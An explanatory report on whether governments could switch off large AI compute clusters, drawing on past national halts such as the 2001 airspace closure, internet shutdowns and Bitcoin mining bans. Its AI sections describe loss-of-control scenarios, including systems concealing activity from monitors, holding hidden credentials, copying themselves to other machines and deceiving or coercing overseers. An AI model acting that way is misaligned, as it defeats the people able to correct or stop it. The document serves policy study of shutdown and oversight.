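# Government shutdown powers and whether large AI compute clusters can be switched off

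## What it means to switch off AI computing

Shutting down artificial intelligence (AI) computing means deliberately stopping the machines that train and run AI systems. A company can stop its own machines at any time, while a government does so through a shutdown order, a binding instruction to stop a model, a facility, a network link or a power supply. Interest in such orders grew quickly in 2026. In July, members of both main US parties introduced a bill that would make AI developers keep the means to stop their systems. On September 18, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, set up an expert panel whose tasks include studying an emergency stop, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). The press usually calls such a device a "kill switch", a term from factories, where one lever cuts the power to every machine in the building.

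### The machines and the model

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. A single accelerator would take far too long to train a leading model, so companies link thousands of them with fast networks and use them as one machine, called an AI compute cluster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the standard building block, a cabinet or "rack" a little over two metres tall that holds 72 Nvidia GPUs. Each rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, which is enough for 100 American homes and about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data centre draws. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat into the air.

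Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, counts nearby buildings with a common owner or operator as one data centre, usually when they are less than 10 kilometres apart. The largest it knows of is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, whose computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts and has the computing power of nearly 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, while New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. These numbers are estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80% of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and warns that sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find and may together use substantial power.

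Many developers rent machines from cloud companies, which group their data centres into regions. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a region is a geographic area with at least three physically separate groups of data centres. AWS starts, stops and configures the machines in all its regions through software called the control plane, so a customer can run the same program on several continents.

To train a model, a cluster processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are saved as a file. Serving the model, also called inference, means loading that file onto accelerators and using it to answer requests. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a few GPUs can run it afterwards. A developer with millions of users fills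 large data centres by running many copies of the model at once, but each copy could run alone.

AI models also don't need to run near their users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo. A model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words, so users would hardly notice if their model moved to another continent.

### The argument and the main reply

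The case for thinking that governments could switch AI off is short:

1. States have halted very large activities within hours or weeks. They have cleared a country's airspace, cut off national internet access and closed an industry.
2. Advanced AI depends on large, fixed, power-hungry sites.
3. So states could halt advanced AI.

The second premise has good support. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, written by advocates of an international halt, says that big data centres need transmission lines, which almost always run above ground, and give off distinctive heat that satellites can detect. Hiding one inside a mountain would not help much. The paper roughly estimates that diesel generators for 10,000 advanced chips would burn a tanker truck of fuel a day, and that 200,000 chips would need twenty. Barnett adds that relatively few large data centres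 hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance.

It is less certain how long the premise will stay true. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, by threefold to sixtyfold a year in the estimates Barnett collects. Suppose a certain ability takes 100,000 accelerators today. It would take 1,000 in a little over four years at the slow rate, or in a little over one year at the fast rate. A site with 1,000 accelerators is much less conspicuous than Colossus 2.

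Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if whatever made the earlier halts work also holds for AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could cause a catastrophe, divides this assumption into three conditions: someone has to identify the dangerous activity in time, the activity has to be in components that the authorities can reach, and stopping it must not create a greater hazard than leaving it alone. The study accepts that these conditions can hold, particularly for systems with clear boundaries and tested stopping procedures. An airliner meets the second condition because it is in one place and has to land. The main dispute is whether an AI system meets it too.

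President Trump said of dangerous machines in 2026 that "we always have something to stop them". *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) contrasts this remark with the objection that powerful AI systems run across many computers at once, so they cannot be switched off at a single point. The objection rests on the fact that a model is a file. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Anyone with the file and a modest number of accelerators can run the model, even if the building where it was made is closed.

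Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, considers a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, and a global one almost impossible. Vermeer also thinks that local measures could have dealt with the incidents seen so far. His view partly supports both the argument from large sites and the reply about files. The two conflict less than they seem to, because people use the word "shutdown" both for stopping large-scale computing and for stopping a particular model.

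### Four goals under one word

At least four different goals go by the name of shutdown, and a measure that fully achieves one of them can leave another untouched.

Ending public access to a model is the least demanding form of shutdown. The developer stops answering requests but leaves the weights in place. Something close to this happened on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and by July 1 the public model was available worldwide again. Access could return this quickly because the order had cut off users but left the models intact.

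Stopping every copy of a model is far harder, even when the developer cooperates. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and saves many intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Thieves or insiders may already have taken a copy. Even if a government deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, may have thousands of holders, and nobody has a list of them.

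Stopping a training run is easier, because the run needs a big cluster for weeks or months and usually occupies a single site. Epoch AI's best guess is that single-site training will remain the norm until about the end of 2027, though it describes this as far from clear. But the developer can later resume an interrupted run from its saved checkpoints unless someone prevents it. A data centre may also host jobs for many customers, and cutting off the whole building to end one run ends the others too.

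Stopping all large-scale AI computing means shutting it down at every big site, regardless of owner or country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that unplugging an entire data centre also stops any important non-AI computing inside, and recommends keeping the two apart for that reason. A halt to large-scale AI computing would end large training runs and most commercial serving. Small clusters would still work, and a few accelerators are enough to run an existing model, so even this goal, the broadest of the four, does not include stopping every copy of a model.

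Whether it matters more to stop training or inference depends on where the danger lies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict inference and post-training, the tuning of a model after its main training. It notes that if a dangerous model already exists, controls on training become much less relevant and governments have to turn to inference. The argument that AI computing can be switched off because it runs at large, visible sites is therefore strongest before a dangerous model exists.

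Legislators have begun to distinguish between some kinds of shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill from July 2026, lists stopping a system's inference, ending user access to it and suspending particular accounts as separate actions that a developer must be able to carry out. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used the single term "full shutdown" to cover the training run, the model and its derivatives.

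### The six-rung ladder

Once the goal is settled, several parties could act on it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the options as a ladder. It focuses on loss of control, a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer; deployer (the firm putting the model to use) | The system conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
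| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; revocation of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
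| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, operator of a shared building | One missed path is enough to keep the link open, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computing abroad |

In a hypothetical case, a developer serves one model from its own data centre in Texas and from rented machines in a cloud region in Ireland. A licensed customer runs a third copy in Ohio, in a colocation building, where many firms rent space and power.

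People can learn from monitoring that there is something to halt, but monitoring doesn't halt anything at the three sites. Access to the logs is also uneven, because the developer can read those from Texas and Ireland, while the Ohio logs belong to the customer. On the second rung, the developer and the cloud company cancel the passwords and access tokens that let the model reach outside systems, and take the Texas and Irish machines off the internet. The accelerators there keep computing, but the public can no longer use the service. On the third rung, the developer closes the program at both sites, which stops the computing and frees the hardware for other work.

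The model in Ohio is still running. The developer's licence may forbid what the customer is doing, but it doesn't give the developer a technical means of shutting the model down. The fourth step is for the operator of the Ohio building to turn off the customer's racks, or everything in the building, including other tenants' equipment. If the operator refuses, the authorities can have internet carriers cut every line into the site. The model would then keep running in isolation, and someone inside could still copy the weights onto a drive and walk out. The last step is for the utility to disconnect the building from the grid, at which point on-site batteries and generators take over.

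The second step would have been enough if the goal had been to end public access to the developer's own service. None of the steps would stop every copy of the model. Even with all three sites powered off, the weights remain on the drives in Texas, Ireland and Ohio, and the model could be restarted elsewhere from any of those drives.

Colgan and colleagues put the grid last because cutting it is the least precise and most costly of the six actions. It becomes relevant when the other five (rungs 1 to 5) have failed, which they think could happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act, because the system is operating on its own. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people in charge may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable system could cause all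 four failures by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise give the order, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. The evidence that systems could do this is still partial. The white paper cites signs that AI agents may be able to evade monitoring in tests, and cases in which agents obtained and used credentials without their operators' knowledge.

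The ladder was designed for emergencies in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that someone can identify. Colgan and colleagues exclude agents that can re-establish themselves on other machines faster than people can detect them and issue an order. They write that shutdown is unlikely to work against such agents.

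## How governments have halted large activities within hours

A government can stop an activity across a whole country within hours of giving the order. In 2011, Egypt's internet providers took most of their networks offline in about twenty minutes, and in 2001, US air traffic controllers cleared the country's airspace in a few hours. Both cases were recorded in enough detail to trace the order from the people who gave it to the people who carried it out, and to identify what continued despite it. The COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020 went differently because governments had to reach millions of households instead of a few organisations.

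### The US airspace closure of 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. In 2001 its 22 regional centres handled aircraft en route, its national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, oversaw the daily flow of traffic, and its headquarters in Washington had ultimate responsibility for the system.

By 9:03 on the morning of September 11, hijackers had flown two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York. Regional air traffic centres reacted first. *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement based on radar data, recordings and interviews, describes how Boston Center decided at once to stop all departures from its airports. By 9:05 New York Center had barred aircraft from taking off, landing or flying through its airspace. At 9:25 a manager at the Command Center asked headquarters whether to stop take-offs nationwide.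 The Command Center gave the order while executives were still discussing it.

Such an order, called a ground stop, does not affect aircraft already in flight. At 9:42 the Command Center learned from television that a plane had struck the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as its national operations manager, then ordered all FAA facilities to instruct every airborne aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Controllers were already in radio contact with each pilot, so the Command Center only had to tell the facilities, and the facilities only had to tell the pilots. About 4,500 commercial and private aircraft landed without incident.

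Accounts differ on how long this took. According to *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), a history from the US National Archives, the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights at 12:16 p.m., about two and a half hours after Sliney's order. AIN (2007), an aviation trade newspaper, reports an official FAA time of 2:16 p.m. for the last non-emergency civil flight, which would make it four and a half hours. Aircraft counts also vary, from 4,300 to 4,873. Airliners seem to have landed faster than other aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta said that 2,100 civil transports were on the ground within two hours.

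It is also unclear whether Sliney was supposed to make these decisions. Slade Gorton, a member of the 9/11 Commission, suggested at a hearing that they belonged to someone higher up. Sliney answered in his testimony that his job was to keep the airspace running safely and that this gave him the authority. Monte Belger, a senior FAA official at the time, agreed, and said that staff at the Command Center made ground-stop decisions every day, though never before on this scale.

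The order to land had no such everyday precedent, but in 1971 the FAA and the military had written a guide to diverting civil aircraft in a defence emergency, and the FAA had grounded civil aircraft at least three times for exercises. AIN found that the actions of September 11 closely matched the guide, although the officials in charge probably didn't know about it. The FAA retrieved it from its archives afterwards. The plan therefore contributed little to the speed of the response. Controllers could act quickly because they had a familiar power, radio contact with everyone concerned, and a manager willing to act before headquarters had decided.

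The military response shows how much the last of these mattered. To get help from fighter aircraft, a coordinator at FAA headquarters was supposed to ask the Pentagon's command centre, which would ask the defence secretary's office. The order would then pass down the military chain of command. At 9:36 controllers in Cleveland asked about fighters for United 93, the fourth hijacked plane. Thirteen minutes later the FAA's Command Center was still suggesting that someone at headquarters should decide, and nobody there ever made the request. Permission to shoot down hijacked airliners reached the regional air defence headquarters at 10:31, 28 minutes after United 93 had crashed.

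During the closure, controllers still released medical, military and police flights and gave each one its own code so they could recognise it on radar, according to a second account in AIN (2007). Hundreds of jets bound for the United States landed in other countries, many of them in Canada, which soon closed its own airspace.

The hijackers also escaped the closure, because an order to land works only if the pilot obeys it. On three of the four planes, they had switched off the transponders, which broadcast an aircraft's identity and altitude. American 77 flew towards Washington for 36 minutes without any controller noticing it. United 93 stayed in the air for 21 minutes after Sliney's order and crashed while its passengers were fighting the hijackers. The closure stopped thousands of harmless flights but none of the four hijacked ones. It may still have helped, because a hijacked plane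 is easier to spot in an empty sky, and no aircraft can stay up for longer than its fuel lasts.

### How a country disappears from the internet

The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, called autonomous systems, most of which belong to internet providers, companies or universities. A network can receive data only after its routers, the machines that direct traffic, announce to neighbouring networks which blocks of addresses they can reach. The neighbours pass the announcement on, and routers all over the world soon have a path to each block in their tables. These announcements follow a common standard, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP).

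An operator can also withdraw an announcement. The neighbours then delete the path and pass on the withdrawal, until no router abroad has an entry for that block. Suppose an Egyptian provider has withdrawn its announcement for a block that includes a Cairo newspaper's website, and someone in Paris tries to open the site. A router at the French provider looks up the address, finds no path and discards the request. The newspaper's computer and the undersea cable still work, but nothing sent from abroad reaches the computer.

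Withdrawing internet routes mainly blocks incoming traffic. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) found that some virus-infected computers in Egypt kept sending data out of the country during its shutdown. Outgoing traffic alone is of little use to ordinary users, because loading a web page requires a reply.

An operator can also cut a network off by unplugging equipment or filtering traffic. Unplugging requires staff to visit every site, and to return to reconnect it. Filters discard packets of data while leaving the route announcements in place. They allow exceptions and are harder to detect from outside because the routing tables look normal. Withdrawing the announcements is cruder, but an operator can do it remotely and reverse it just as fast.

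### Egypt in January 2011

On January 25, 2011, protesters in Egypt began calling for President Hosni Mubarak to resign. Users reported that they could not reach Twitter, and two days later the government ordered a complete internet shutdown.

Dainotti and colleagues used public routing records to reconstruct what happened next. At 20:00 GMT on January 27, routers abroad had paths to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. Over the next two hours, 236 of them disappeared. From 22:12, shortly after midnight in Cairo, roughly 2,500 more disappeared within 20 minutes. By 23:30 only 176 were left. *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (Cowie, 2011), written that same evening for the monitoring company Renesys, listed four big providers that had gone offline along with all their customers, including banks, schools and embassies. The cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt kept working.

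The government could do this so quickly because very few companies connected Egypt to the outside world. Most, if not all, of the undersea cables led to a single building in Cairo, the Ramses Exchange, which was also the main connection point of the state-controlled telecommunications company. The private companies also depended on the state. Craig Labovitz, chief scientist of the network security firm Arbor Networks, said in CircleID's *Egyptian Government Shuts Down Most Internet and Cell Services* that in centralised countries with few cables, network owners usually hold strict government licences.

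The Egyptian government's legal powers over mobile operators were in place before the protests. On January 28, the authorities told operators to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone stated that Egyptian law gave the authorities the right to issue the order and obliged the company to comply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Egypt orders mobile phone carriers to suspend service* (2011). The authorities also used emergency provisions of the telecommunications law to make the operators send pro-government text messages. NDN's *Vodafone "Forced" to Send Pro-Government Messages in Egypt* (2011) notes that the country had been under a state of emergency since 1967, with a brief interruption.

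According to its statement in Converge Digest's *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt* (2011), Vodafone also complied because the authorities could have closed the network themselves, and restoring service would then have taken much longer. Refusing would have left the company worse off and kept nobody online. The government's ability to act directly made its order more effective, which is one reason why less forceful shutdown measures may work better when a government can credibly threaten more forceful ones.

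One provider, Noor Group, at first kept all 83 of its routes. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange, so observers guessed that the government had spared it for economic reasons, though nobody confirmed this. Those routes disappeared too on the evening of January 31. A few address blocks belonging to the state provider stayed reachable throughout via foreign carriers.

The providers reconnected as quickly as they had disconnected. The first route announcements reappeared at 09:29 GMT on February 2, and 27 minutes later more than 2,500 address blocks were back in routing tables around the world. The shutdown had lasted about five and a half days. It was a nearly complete technical success, but it didn't end the protests. Dainotti and colleagues think it may have brought more people onto the streets. Mubarak resigned on February 11.

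Libya's government tried the same method that month. It faced even fewer obstacles because one state-owned network dominated the country and only two undersea cables served it. On February 19 it withdrew its routes for the second night running. The routes came back after about an hour, but hardly any traffic flowed until the next morning. The researchers conclude that engineers had used the hour to set up filters. Satellite connections, which bypassed the state network, also failed during a later, longer shutdown, probably because someone was jamming the signal.

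### Afghanistan in 2025 and Iran in 2026

The Taliban, who have ruled Afghanistan since 2021, started by cutting internet access in individual provinces. On September 15, 2025, a spokesman for the governor of Balkh announced that the Taliban leader had banned fibre-optic internet there to "prevent vice". Cuts in other provinces followed. The Internet Society (2025), a non-profit that tracks shutdowns, mentions failed negotiations between the telecommunications companies and the government, so the companies evidently objected but could not stop the order.

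Afghanistan's nationwide shutdown began at about 5 p.m. on September 29. *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (Belson, 2025) describes it using data from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. The number of Afghan address blocks that routers abroad could reach fell from 604 to 197 in 20 minutes and kept falling for another hour and a half. Kabul lost its connection about half an hour after the other regions. A few blocks stayed reachable, some through a Pakistani carrier. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity at 1% of its normal level, according to CADE's *Internet restored in Afghanistan after 48-hour shutdown* (2025).

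Mobile phones also failed, and the government lost its own means of communication. *Out of reach* (2025), a briefing by the United Nations mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) based on 111 interviews, reports that law enforcement agencies used high-frequency radio and sent messengers by motorcycle. Offices could not process passports. Some business owners travelled to the Iranian border to buy Iranian SIM cards, but most people had no alternative. Health workers reported deaths that they blamed on the shutdown, including those of five malnourished children in Badghis province on the first night, when an understaffed hospital could not call in its doctors.

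Service returned after 48 hours. An official told reporters that the prime minister had ordered the restoration, but the government never gave an official reason for the shutdown. A journalist told UNAMA that even some government departments had only been "informed of the cut". The episode shows that a state can shut down a service very quickly without having worked out how the shutdown will affect its own operations.

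Iran's authorities had prepared much better and kept their shutdowns going far longer. The first began on the evening of January 8, 2026, during nationwide protests over the economy. Traffic fell to a fraction of a percent of earlier levels, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown*. SBS (2026) reported that this blackout lasted 20 days. The second followed the US and Israeli attack on February 28 and cut off more than 99% of the country, according to The National (2026). On its 37th day, NetBlocks called it the longest nationwide shutdown on record in any country, according to CP24's *Iran internet blackout is longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026). Cloudflare (2026) reported that access began to return on May 26, after almost three months.

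Iran probably could not have sustained a shutdown of that length if it had also disabled the government, as the shutdown in Afghanistan did. Iran had a slow, separate domestic network that kept a few basic services, state-controlled news and messaging platforms running while the country was cut off from the rest of the world. There were also signs in January of whitelisting, which means blocking everyone except approved users or services. The shutdown still badly hurt ordinary Iranians. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) describes job losses and young people whose online incomes disappeared.

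It was difficult to tell when the shutdown ended. In late May NetBlocks put connectivity, the ability of devices to get online, at about 86% of its earlier level, while Kentik, which measures how much data moves, put traffic at only about 40%. The explanation in Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026 New Hybrid Model of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) is that the authorities had reopened the international gateways, which automated monitors abroad register as a recovery, but kept bandwidth very low. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) still described the restoration as partial on June 5.

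### The COVID-19 lockdowns

In early 2020, governments tried to halt ordinary social life to slow the spread of COVID-19. They could close airports, railway stations and schools by instructing a limited number of organisations, much as Egypt did when it shut down its internet. Keeping people at home was harder because every household had to cooperate.

Even a short gap between news of a shutdown and its start gives people time to leave. Officials in Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million, announced at about 2 a.m. on January 23 that they would stop trains, flights and public transport at 10 a.m. The mayor later said about five million people had already left, because of the Lunar New Year holiday or the epidemic. On the evening of March 7, Italian newspapers obtained a draft of the decree that would seal off Lombardy, and people rushed to Milan's stations to catch trains south before the prime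 minister signed it.

India locked down its population of more than 1.3 billion with about four hours' notice. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the lockdown on television at 8 p.m. on March 24, and it began at midnight. Transport and most businesses stopped. Migrant workers in the cities lost their wages and had no trains home, so despite the order to stay put, great numbers of them set out on foot for villages sometimes hundreds of kilometres away.

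Legal authority also lagged in some places. On the evening of March 23, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told people in Britain to stay at home, but the regulations that let the police in England enforce this only took effect at 1 p.m. on March 26. In the United States each state decided for itself, and several never issued a statewide stay-at-home order. Wisconsin issued one, but its supreme court struck the order down in May because the health department had not followed the required procedure.

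It is also unclear how much of the halt came from the orders. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to compare American businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. Customer visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the drop. Most people who stayed away did so by choice, apparently out of fear of infection. A government can announce a lockdown in one evening, but compliance depends largely on whether people agree with it.

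### Five conditions for a fast halt

The differences between these cases suggest five conditions that make a fast halt possible.

| Condition | US airspace, 2001 | Internet shutdowns, 2011–2026 | COVID-19 lockdowns, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few choke points | Yes: pilots depended on a small number of control facilities | Yes: a few providers in Egypt, a single dominant one in Libya | For transport and shops, but not for households |
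| Authority already in force | Yes: controllers stopped departures every day | Yes in Egypt, through law and licences; Afghanistan's rulers gave no official reason | Uneven: almost three days' delay in England, a defeat in court in Wisconsin |
| A working channel for orders | Yes between controllers and pilots; no between the FAA and the military | Yes at first, but the Afghan shutdown disabled the authorities' own phones | Television reached most people, with little control over what they did next |
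| Visible non-compliance | Mostly: radar showed who was still flying, but three hijacked planes sent no transponder signal | Yes for withdrawn routes; much less for filters and low bandwidth | In streets and shops, but not in private homes |
| A cost that leaders will accept | Yes, for about two days | Two days in Afghanistan, five and a half in Egypt, almost three months in Iran | Weeks or months, with exemptions for essential work |

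A choke point is a firm or facility that an activity has to pass through and that can stop it. The number of choke points largely determines how many people have to obey. Egypt's shutdown needed the cooperation of only a few companies, which is most of the reason it was faster than a lockdown. Authority and a working communication channel matter because an emergency leaves no time to create them. Sliney could act within minutes because both already existed.

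Authorities need to see non-compliance to know where to apply force. Any network engineer in the world can check whether an Egyptian provider has withdrawn its routes, but nobody can easily check how many guests a family has. The Libyan and Iranian cases suggest that the most convenient signal to watch may be the wrong one.

The fifth condition concerns leaders, so harm to everyone else counts only as far as leaders care about it. Iran's leaders put up with a shutdown that would probably have brought down an elected government. They had also reduced the harm to themselves by building a domestic network beforehand. The FAA, in contrast, began gradually reopening US airspace after two days.

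The largest AI compute clusters appear to meet some of these conditions, since they are few and conspicuous and each has an owner whom a government can telephone. A government would still need the legal authority to order a shutdown, a contact able to carry it out, and leaders willing to accept the resulting losses. It could settle the first two in advance. The comparison with past shutdowns is weakest where participants want to evade the order. Nearly all the pilots in the air on September 11 were glad to land, and the Egyptian providers gained nothing by resisting. A developer in a commercial race or an AI system that has escaped its operators may have reason to resist, as the hijackers did.

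The evidence is also skewed toward halts that worked, because people remember and study those, and the methods of study add to the bias. Monitoring groups detect internet shutdowns by looking for sudden drops in traffic, so they record nothing if a minister orders a shutdown and the providers stall until the minister gives up. The permission to shoot down airliners on September 11 arrived too late to matter, and it is on record only because a national commission investigated that morning minute by minute.

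For this reason the table cannot show how often a government that meets all five conditions succeeds. It shows what several successful halts had in common and where the less successful ones fell short. Bitcoin mining is a better test because it runs on computers, earns money for the people who do it, and can move to another building or country if it is banned. Several governments have tried to ban it.

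## Bitcoin mining bans as a test of switching off computing

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Computers around the world keep a public record of payments and add a new group of payments, called a block, about every ten minutes. To add a block, a computer must guess numbers until one passes a mathematical test. The computers' owners, called miners, earn new bitcoins for each block they add. In an example from the *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024), a miner that makes 0.001% of the world's guesses can expect to add one block in 100,000.

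Anyone can estimate how many guesses all miners make per second, a figure called the hash rate. The public record includes a number, the difficulty *D*, that sets how rare a winning guess is: miners need *D* × 2³² guesses on average to find one. If a new block appears every *t* seconds, then

hash rate ≈ *D* × 2³² ÷ *t*

A difficulty of 25 trillion and a block every 600 seconds give an estimate of about 179 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 179 quintillion guesses a second. If a third of the machines stop, blocks take 15 minutes and the estimate drops to 119 EH/s. The software later lowers the difficulty so that blocks take ten minutes again. Miners find about 144 blocks a day, so chance alone typically shifts a one-day estimate by about 8% and a weekly average by 3%.

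Locating the machines is much harder. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the winnings. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, asks several large pools which countries their members' internet addresses belong to. A miner can hide its location by connecting through a server in another country.

### China's ban in 2021

China had three quarters of the world's bitcoin mining in September 2019 and still had about half in early 2021. The central government had discouraged mining for years, but Fortune (2021) reported that authorities in some remote areas welcomed it for the revenue.

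On May 21, 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that the country would "crack down on bitcoin mining and trading behaviour". Vice Premier Liu He chaired the committee. The cabinet had not targeted mining companies before, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. Several mining firms halted all or part of their Chinese operations within days, although the committee had not issued specific rules (TechNode, 2021).

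The provinces set the rules, and China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) lists their orders. Inner Mongolia announced on May 25 that it would supervise possible mining sites, from power plants to internet cafes. Qinghai closed all mining projects on June 9, and on June 12 Yunnan set an end-of-June deadline for cleaning up its miners' power use.

Sichuan, which had been lenient until then, ordered mines to close on Friday, June 18. Ye and Feng report in *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining* that the notice named 26 suspected mining companies and told the local branch of State Grid, the state-owned utility, to close them by Sunday. Electricity suppliers also had to investigate their other customers, cut off any miners at once and report back by June 25. Officials would track electricity use and file daily reports. The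 province's mines lost power early on Sunday.

The world's hash rate reached its lowest point on June 27, 37 days after the committee's statement and a week after the Sichuan power cut. The government ordered power companies that it controlled to cut off the miners' electricity, so it didn't have to persuade thousands of miners to cooperate.

Many owners sold their machines or sent them abroad. Estecahandy (2023), in *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, reports that trucks full of mining machines crossed into Kazakhstan. A sales manager there received dozens of calls a day from Chinese owners looking for space. Other machines went to the United States, especially Texas. Between April and August, the US share of world mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%, according to Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*.

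### How much stopped and how much came back

The world's hash rate fell 38% in June, according to Rauchs. China's share in May had been 44%, in the Cambridge figures that The Cryptonomist reproduces. If miners elsewhere carried on at the same rate, the whole fall happened in China, so about 86% of Chinese mining (38/44) stopped within roughly a month. If miners elsewhere expanded in June, the figure was higher.

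The Cambridge data also show how much mining came back. The table combines the monthly shares with rates from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Most of the world totals come from dividing a country's rate by its share.

| Month | World total (EH/s) | China's reported share | China's reported rate (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 149 | 53% | 79 |
| June 2021 | 120 | 34% | 41 |
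| August 2021 | 121 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 137 | 22% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 188 | 21% | 40 |

Nobody could have built 30 EH/s of hidden mines in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many Chinese miners had kept running by connecting through foreign servers, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. In August its data placed 9% of the world's mining, about 11 EH/s, in Germany and Ireland, where the researchers knew of hardly any mines.

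The reported zero is therefore almost certainly too low. But miners can't disguise the world total, so its collapse in June means that most Chinese machines did stop. Most likely, miners switched off in June, and some resumed in July and August under foreign addresses, then reappeared in the Chinese figures in September.

By January 2022, China's reported hash rate was back to half of what it had been a year earlier. The world total recovered faster, reaching 194 EH/s on December 21, close to its level before the ban, and a record 248 EH/s in February. Leakage, the part of a banned activity that moves, hides or resumes, explains only some of this recovery. Over the year to January 2022, miners outside China added about 78 EH/s, twice what China lost, and some of that came from new machines they would have bought anyway. One company quoted in The Information's *China's Bid to Squash Bitcoin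 Mining* was already planning to add 100,000 machines in North America, equivalent to 10 EH/s.

Bitcoin's rules almost guarantee such a recovery. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network pays out the same number of new coins however many machines compete for them. Once the difficulty has adjusted to a 38% fall, each remaining machine earns about 1.6 times as many coins as before. A ban in one country therefore makes mining more profitable everywhere else. The idle machines are easy to ship and need few staff and no grid connection. Unless the ban permanently lowers the price of bitcoin, worldwide mining should eventually return to its old level.

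### Kazakhstan in January 2022

The new machines strained Kazakhstan's old power grid. Electricity consumption grew by 8% in 2021, compared with 1–2% in a normal year. The government estimated that unregistered miners were using up to 1.2 gigawatts, twice as much as registered ones, according to BusinessLIVE's *Kazakhstan crackdown has outsize effect on bitcoin mining* (2022).

Kazakhstan's miners first lost their internet connection as a side effect of the government's attempt to control violent protests over fuel prices. On January 5, 2022, the authorities shut down the internet nationwide. Cloudflare (2022) observed brief restorations around the president's public announcements. A mining machine sends and receives very little data, but without a connection it can't receive new blocks or submit its own. The world's hash rate fell by 13.4%, from about 205 to 177 EH/s, according to bne IntelliNews'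 *Internet blackouts amid Kazakhstan crisis ‘knock 13.4% off Bitcoin hashrate’* (2022). The loss of 28 EH/s is close to Kazakhstan's highest monthly rate, 27 EH/s in October. Daily estimates are noisy, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that nearly all Kazakh mining stopped.

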